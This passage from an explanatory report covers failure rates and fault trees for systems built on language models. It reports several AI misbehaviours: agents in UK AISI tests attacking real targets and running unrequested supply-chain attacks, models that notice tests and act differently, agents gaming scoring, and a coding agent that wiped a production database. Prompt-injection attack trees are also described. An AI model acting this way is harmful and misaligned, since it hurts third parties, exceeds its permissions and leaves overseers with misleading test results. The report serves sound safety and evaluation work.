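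The row an engineer uses should depend on the top event. If a customer needs working software, a program that gets a passing score without working is a failure. If the top event is an agent exceeding its permissions, some of the cheating may belong under it as a separate basic event with its own rate.

Honest work can also be hard to score. On MyPCBench, a set of office and personal tasks, GPT-5.5 officially scored 45.1 per cent with a judge that relied on screenshots. Hu and colleagues obtained 85.0 per cent when they let the judge also read the agent's typed commands and the resulting output. Their figure counts the best of three attempts, so the change to the judge explains only part of the increase.

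### Two tests by the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, set agents a hacking exercise. It later discovered that agents had taken action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, says the attempts were unsuccessful and that AISI knows of no harm.

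The settings were very different from those of an ordinary product. According to Scientific American, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they could reach the outside world without breaking out of anything. For GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI had also switched off the classifiers meant to prevent misuse in hacking.

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2 per cent, but that average may not describe any of the seven models in the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for one. If the 122 runs were split equally among the models, the rate would be about 50 per cent for Mythos 5, 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the other five. AISI also counted 19 actions, but several came from the same run.

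The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported another AISI result in September. In a simulated exercise, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the exercise. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

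Both results are conditional probabilities, and an engineer would need the conditions' frequencies to turn them into rates for a real service. As an invented example, suppose that one assignment in 10,000 resembles AISI's simulation and that the missing classifiers would stop nine attacks in ten. The rate for GPT-6 Astra would then be:

0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.292 ≈ 0.000003

That is about three attacks in a million assignments, so a service with a million assignments a day would still have about three attacks a day. The real figure could be higher or lower, because agents might also attack during assignments that look nothing like a hacking exercise, and AISI's tests give no rate for those. The tests are better evidence that switching off safeguards and allowing internet access is dangerous, and that GPT-6 Astra needs tighter limits than GPT-5.6 Sol in this setting.

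### Models that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Some cars have done this too. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to distinguish tests from real use during training without anyone intending it.

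In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and may not change its behaviour if it does.

Some evidence suggests that behaviour does change. The OpenAI and Apollo Research study that reported a large fall in scheming also found that models acted covertly less often when their written reasoning mentioned a test. The researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the fall. Those models date from 2025, and current ones may differ. In 2026, METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored, which suggests that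 they treated the exercise as a test.

The effect on a failure rate could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of assignments when it recognises a test and 2 per cent when it doesn't, and that it thinks it is in a test for 80 per cent of test assignments but only 5 per cent of real ones:

test rate = (0.8 × 0.001) + (0.2 × 0.02) = 0.0048

rate in use = (0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.019

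The test would understate the real rate by a factor of four. A test could also overstate the rate, since an agent that believes a hacking exercise is a game might attack targets it would leave alone if it thought they were real.

### Updates and monitoring

A software update can make a car's test results out of date. Under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates in Europe and elsewhere, a carmaker has to assess whether an update affects any system that the authorities approved, and contact them again if it does.

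A company that builds on someone else's language model may have less control over changes. Zhao lists the parts of a service that can alter its failure rate: the model, its instructions, the way it samples answers, the documents it retrieves, its filters, and the routing that decides which model answers. He cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found that ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions a few months apart. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, includes such version drift among fifteen ways these systems fail, but does not estimate how often it causes a failure.

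Frequent updates limit how low a failure rate a company can demonstrate. To support a limit of one failure in a million assignments, it needs 3 million assignments without a failure, which would take 300 days at 10,000 a day. If the model changes every month and each new version needs fresh evidence, the company will never collect enough. It could reuse some of the evidence if it could show that an update had not changed the relevant behaviour, and Zhao notes that software engineers have methods for this. He suggests light monitoring between full assessments, with a list of changes that would require a new full assessment.

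Monitoring is easier in some ways for a model service than for a car, because the company can often record everything an agent did and can withdraw a bad update from all its customers at once. But an agent's errors can be harder to notice than a crash, and a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may go undetected for months. BMW's team watches for clusters of emergency stops. A company with an agent could similarly watch for reversed payments, restored files and customer complaints, and take away the agent's access to the tool involved. This monitoring limits the damage if the measured failure rate is wrong, but it will miss errors that leave no such trace.

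### Matching tests with real use

A company could check whether an agent's measured failure rate holds after deployment by comparing a test with real use of the same version, with the same tools, permissions and judge. It would publish the test rate before release, then draw a random sample of real assignments and have people check them for silent errors. About 100 failures in the test and 100 in real use would establish the ratio of the two rates to within roughly a third. If one assignment in 1,000 fails, each sample would need about 100,000 assignments.

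If the rates differed, the company could run copies of the real assignments in the test environment, with customers' permission. If the failure rate there matches the rate in real use, the original test had the wrong mix of assignments, and reweighting the assignments would correct it. If it stays at the old test level, the cause is more likely to be the environment, perhaps because the simulated tools behave differently or because the model detects that it is being tested. Grouping the results by assignment length would show whether the model fails long assignments more often than its failure rate on short ones predicts. To learn whether the failure rate changes within a task, the company could repeatedly run the same task cut off at several points, as Ruiqi Zhao suggests.

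OpenAI's simulated deployment did much of this for chat, but its largest error involved the use of a tool, and forecasts from public chat data were much worse for misbehaviour tied to agents. If the ratio of the rate in real use to the rate in testing stayed between one and three over several updates, an engineer could multiply the test rate by three and use the result in a fault tree. But if the ratio was two for one version and fifty for the next, the engineer could not estimate the rate in real use from the test rate, however many test runs the company had made.

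## Published fault trees for systems built on language models

An engineer who trusts a failure rate for a language model still needs a fault tree to put it in, and hardly anyone has published one for a system built on such a model. This section covers attempts that date from 2023 or later, include a language model as a component that can fail, and combine numbers into a result for a named outcome. It excludes the larger literature in which language models draw or read fault trees for other machines. For example, *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic* (Clegg, Habli and McDermid, 2024) uses GPT-4 to analyse an aircraft's wheel brakes.

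A search of the preprint server arXiv up to November 2026 found only one attempt at a fault tree with measured failure rates for a system built on language models. The search covered fault trees, attack trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and safety cases. It included separate queries for medical assistants, robots and agents, but not for driving, customer service or coding agents. Companies may also have unpublished fault trees.

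### Three models and a vote

The exception is the chemical-hazard system of Tunctürk and colleagues, in which three models take a majority vote on the hazard statements in a web page. The top event is a list that differs from the official record. Each model has a basic event, "this model returns a wrong list", and its probability comes from 267 usable test runs. The researchers also gave the vote an event of its own, because the software that merges the answers can fail too:

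P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × P(at least two models fail)

Here v is the probability that the vote itself fails. Adding more models can't bring the system's failure probability below v. The researchers had no data on v and assumed 0.001. If v were 0.05, the system would fail on 8.3 to 10.8 per cent of demands, which is hardly better than the second-best model alone (8.2 to 12.6 per cent).

Voting also did not beat the best model. GPT-5-mini got all 90 of its runs right, while Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, failed in 30. The vote corrected 36 of these 37 failures. In the other case, a server error had removed Gemini's answer, so GPT-5-mini and Qwen had to agree, but Qwen left out a statement. The researchers' network has no event for a missing answer, so it does not cover the combined system's only failure.

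To allow for dependence, Tunctürk and colleagues used a beta factor, which attributes a fraction of a component's failures to a cause that makes all the components fail at once. They applied it to GPT-5-mini, the strongest model, which fails so rarely that raising the fraction from 0 to 1 moved the top of the range only from 6.2 to 7.2 per cent. A likelier danger is that the two weaker models, Gemini and Qwen, fail on the same page and outvote it. Gemini failed in about 10 per cent of runs on substances with several hazard statements. If Qwen had also failed in every run where Gemini did, the system would have failed on about 8 per cent of demands, above the top of the range.

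In the actual runs, the two models never failed together, although about three joint failures would be expected if they failed independently. This is weak evidence that they fail on different pages, because each model's failures came from only a few substances. Of the seven substances with several statements, one accounted for all of Gemini's failures and three for all of Qwen's. With those counts, two unrelated models would fail on different substances four times in seven by chance.

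### Scores and signs of doubt

Other attempts use numbers that are not failure rates. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, follow single paths to an accident. On one path, a corrupted sensor reading leads a warehouse robot into a collision. On another, a corrupted record misleads a banking agent that processes loan documents. For each path they calculate:

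risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) ÷ control effectiveness

Control effectiveness is the probability of a catastrophe without safeguards divided by the probability with them. It is calculated from a Markov model, in which the system moves at random between states such as "compromised", "detected" and "contained". In the model, the probability of a catastrophe within 0.75 seconds is about 77 per cent without the robot's safeguards and about 51 per cent with them, so their effectiveness is about 1.5.

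The robot's final score is about 2.56 million and the banking agent's is about 0.97 million. Karim and colleagues warn that their inputs are uncalibrated and that the scores are only for comparison. But even the comparison mostly reflects the inputs they chose. The robot's score is 2.65 times the agent's, and the robot's severity and amplification values are together 2.64 times as high.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) presents attack trees for a healthcare assistant. The trees end in manipulated medical guidance, leaked patient records or loss of access. One of the attacker's steps is prompt injection, which is slipping instructions into text that the model reads. The paper scores how easy each step is by using the score of a known software vulnerability that resembles it. An OR gate takes the highest score below it, and an AND gate takes the lowest.

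This helps a hospital find the easiest route for an attacker, but the result isn't a probability. If an attack requires two independent steps that each work half the time, it succeeds a quarter of the time, and a third such step would halve that again. Under the lowest-score rule, the third step doesn't change the score. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) has a similar limitation because it rates the likelihood and impact of healthcare risks from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings.

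Some researchers use a language model's own uncertainty measures as inputs to a Bayesian network. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) does this for an actuarial workflow whose stages include preparing data, reviewing it and training a model. It derives each stage's value from the probabilities the language model assigned to the words it wrote. *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (2026) studies a system that looks up documents to answer questions. The paper combines a measure of differences in meaning with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be true, then joins the stages with an OR gate.

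An operator can use these values to spot doubtful answers while the system is running. But a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence, and Vinay lists this overconfidence as one of fifteen failure modes. Before using the values in a fault tree, an engineer would have to check how often answers with a given value are wrong. The question-answering study made this kind of comparison on two benchmarks and lists the poor calibration of the model's self-estimates as a limitation.

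An OR gate also counts an error at any stage as a system failure, even if a later agent corrects it. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead calculates how errors by earlier agents change the next agent's risk. One of its test systems includes a checker that drafts its own answer before reading the other agents' work.

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI and Wisakanto and colleagues also put numbers on chains of events, but in many of those chains the AI does harm by working well. The attempts compare as follows:

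| Work | Top event | What the model's event means | Source of the numbers | Dependence | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunctürk and colleagues | Wrong list of chemical hazards | One model returns a wrong list | Test runs, with an assumed value for the vote | Beta factor, varied from 0 to 1 | Voted answers from the same runs |
| Karim and colleagues | Robot collision or misuse of a banking workflow | Corrupted or delayed decision | Uncalibrated default values | Risk factors treated as independent | Simulation with the same model |
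| *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* | Wrong final answer | Doubt about one stage | The model's uncertainty signals | Bayesian network with a fixed OR gate | Two question-answering benchmarks |
| Nagaraja and Bahsi | Manipulated guidance, leaked records or loss of access | A step that an attacker exploits | Scores of similar software vulnerabilities | Difficulty of early steps affects later ones | Comparison of defences using the same scores |
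| Murray and colleagues (SaferAI) | Damage from cyberattacks | AI raises an attacker's chances or the harm done | Human experts and Claude | Conditional steps and shared benchmark inputs | Human estimates compared with Claude's |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Harm to people, society or nature | A capability or weakness opens a path to harm | Assessors' broad bands | Assessors consider combinations | Written evidence and assumptions for review |

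### Rates without trees, and safety without rates

Some medical researchers have measured failure rates without drawing a fault tree. *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators* (2025) reports the share of queries affected by each kind of failure. The chatbot passes the arithmetic to verified calculators, so the arithmetic is always right. But when simulated clinicians typed in shorthand, the chatbot sometimes entered the wrong values into a calculator that scores the risk of a blood clot in the lung. An engineer could use the rate of these entry errors for a basic event in a fault tree for wrong diagnoses.

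Robot designers have tried to make robots safe without using a failure rate. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025) relies on mathematical guarantees about where the robot can go. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a language model checks each command for 12 categories of hazard before the robot acts.

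Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024), which covers self-driving vehicles, argues that single failure probabilities suit hardware but not software or learned components. It replaces them with histograms of the time between failures, which a computer samples to calculate a distribution for the top event. The technique could be useful for a language model whose failures come in bursts. The result would still depend on the quality of the tree, and the company acknowledges that a tree may omit conditions nobody has thought of.

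Jackson and colleagues point out that classical methods assume analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. This is harder for the broadest risks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers fault trees and event trees for the risk that people lose control of an AI system, then chooses other methods. It objects to event trees partly because a gradual loss of control may have no identifiable trigger.

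### Probabilities in safety cases

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes stating how confident a reader should be in a safety case's main claim, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It applies an existing assurance method to the argument that a model isn't capable enough to help with cyberattacks. The result is a probability that the argument is right, which is easy to mistake for the rate at which the system fails.

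The two are related, and the connection matters most when the limit is very low. Take the illustrative limit from Buhl and colleagues, a one in 10 million chance per year of a mass-casualty event. Suppose that reviewers are 95 per cent confident that a system meets this limit, and that the yearly chance is one in 100 if they are wrong. The overall chance is then about:

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

That is 5,000 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. A company would need far more than 95 per cent confidence, or good evidence that the risk would be small even if the argument were wrong.

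### A tree for an account assistant

A small tree for a customer-service assistant shows which rates a company would need. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 requests a day to change customers' accounts. It proposes each change as a command, and ordinary code checks the command against written rules before carrying it out. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes such checks, which can pass an action, block it, or tell the agent what is wrong and let it try again. The top event is "the system makes an account change that the customer did not ask for". All the probabilities are hypothetical.

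Say that the assistant first proposes a wrong change in 0.6 per cent of requests, and that the check misses one rule-breaking change in 1,000. Engineers in the process industry often multiply the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each layer of protection, as *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains. Here that gives:

10,000 × 0.006 × 0.001 = 0.06 wrong changes a day

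The company would expect one wrong change about every 17 days. But the same paper recommends a fault tree when the layers depend on each other, and whether this check works depends on the kind of error. It can block new bank details for a customer who hasn't passed an identity check. But if a customer asks for a new delivery address and the assistant changes the billing address instead, the check will allow the command because the command breaks no rule.

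The tree therefore needs separate events for changes that break a rule and changes that are valid but wrong:

| Basic event | Hypothetical probability | Could the company measure it today? |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal breaks a rule | 0.004 per request | Yes, from the check's records and a sample of the changes it passed |
| Check passes a rule-breaking change | 0.001 per such proposal | Yes, by submitting changes known to break the rules |
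| Change skips the check | 0.001 per such proposal | Yes, after launch, by comparing account changes with the check's records |
| Assistant revises a blocked proposal into a valid but wrong one | 0.1 per blocked proposal | Yes, if people review the revisions |
| First proposal is valid but wrong | 0.002 per request | Yes, for ordinary customers, if people compare requests with changes |
| Attacker persuades the assistant to propose a harmful change | None given | No, because attackers adapt |

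Leaving attackers aside, the top event can happen in three ways, joined by an OR gate:

- A rule-breaking change gets past the check or skips it: 0.004 × (0.001 + 0.001) = 0.000008
- The check blocks a change and the assistant replaces it with a valid but wrong one: 0.004 × 0.1 = 0.0004
- The first proposal is valid but wrong: 0.002

The total is about 0.0024 per request, or 24 wrong changes a day. That is 400 times the first estimate, even though the check works as well as before. Making the check ten times more accurate would prevent only about one wrong change a month. Sending every blocked request to a person would prevent up to four a day. If the company showed customers each change before making it, and customers caught four out of five wrong ones, the total would fall to about five a day.

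The largest rate also takes the most work to measure, because a valid but wrong change produces no error message. If people compared 50,000 requests with the assistant's first proposals, they would expect to find about 100 such mistakes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 per cent. Complaints would take less work to collect, but some customers won't notice the mistake until a bill goes to the wrong address.

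The skipped check has its own event because real workflows have such gaps. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that wiped a company's production database and all its backups. The workflow gave the agent too much access and had no step for a person to confirm the action. The researchers collected 861 problem reports from 13 frameworks for building agents. These reports can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many workflows ran without trouble. The researchers also wrote a program that looks for design faults before launch, and it found 84 per cent of the faults in their benchmark of 135 workflows. A company could use the program to look for unchecked routes before customers find them.

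As with the refund agent, the engineer could assume that the assistant will propose whatever an attacker asks for. A thief with a stolen password can request a valid change, so the existing rules may not stop the thief. The company could use ordinary code to require a second proof of identity for any change to payment details. The engineer would then need to know how often thieves try and how often they can supply that proof, but not how often they can fool the language model.
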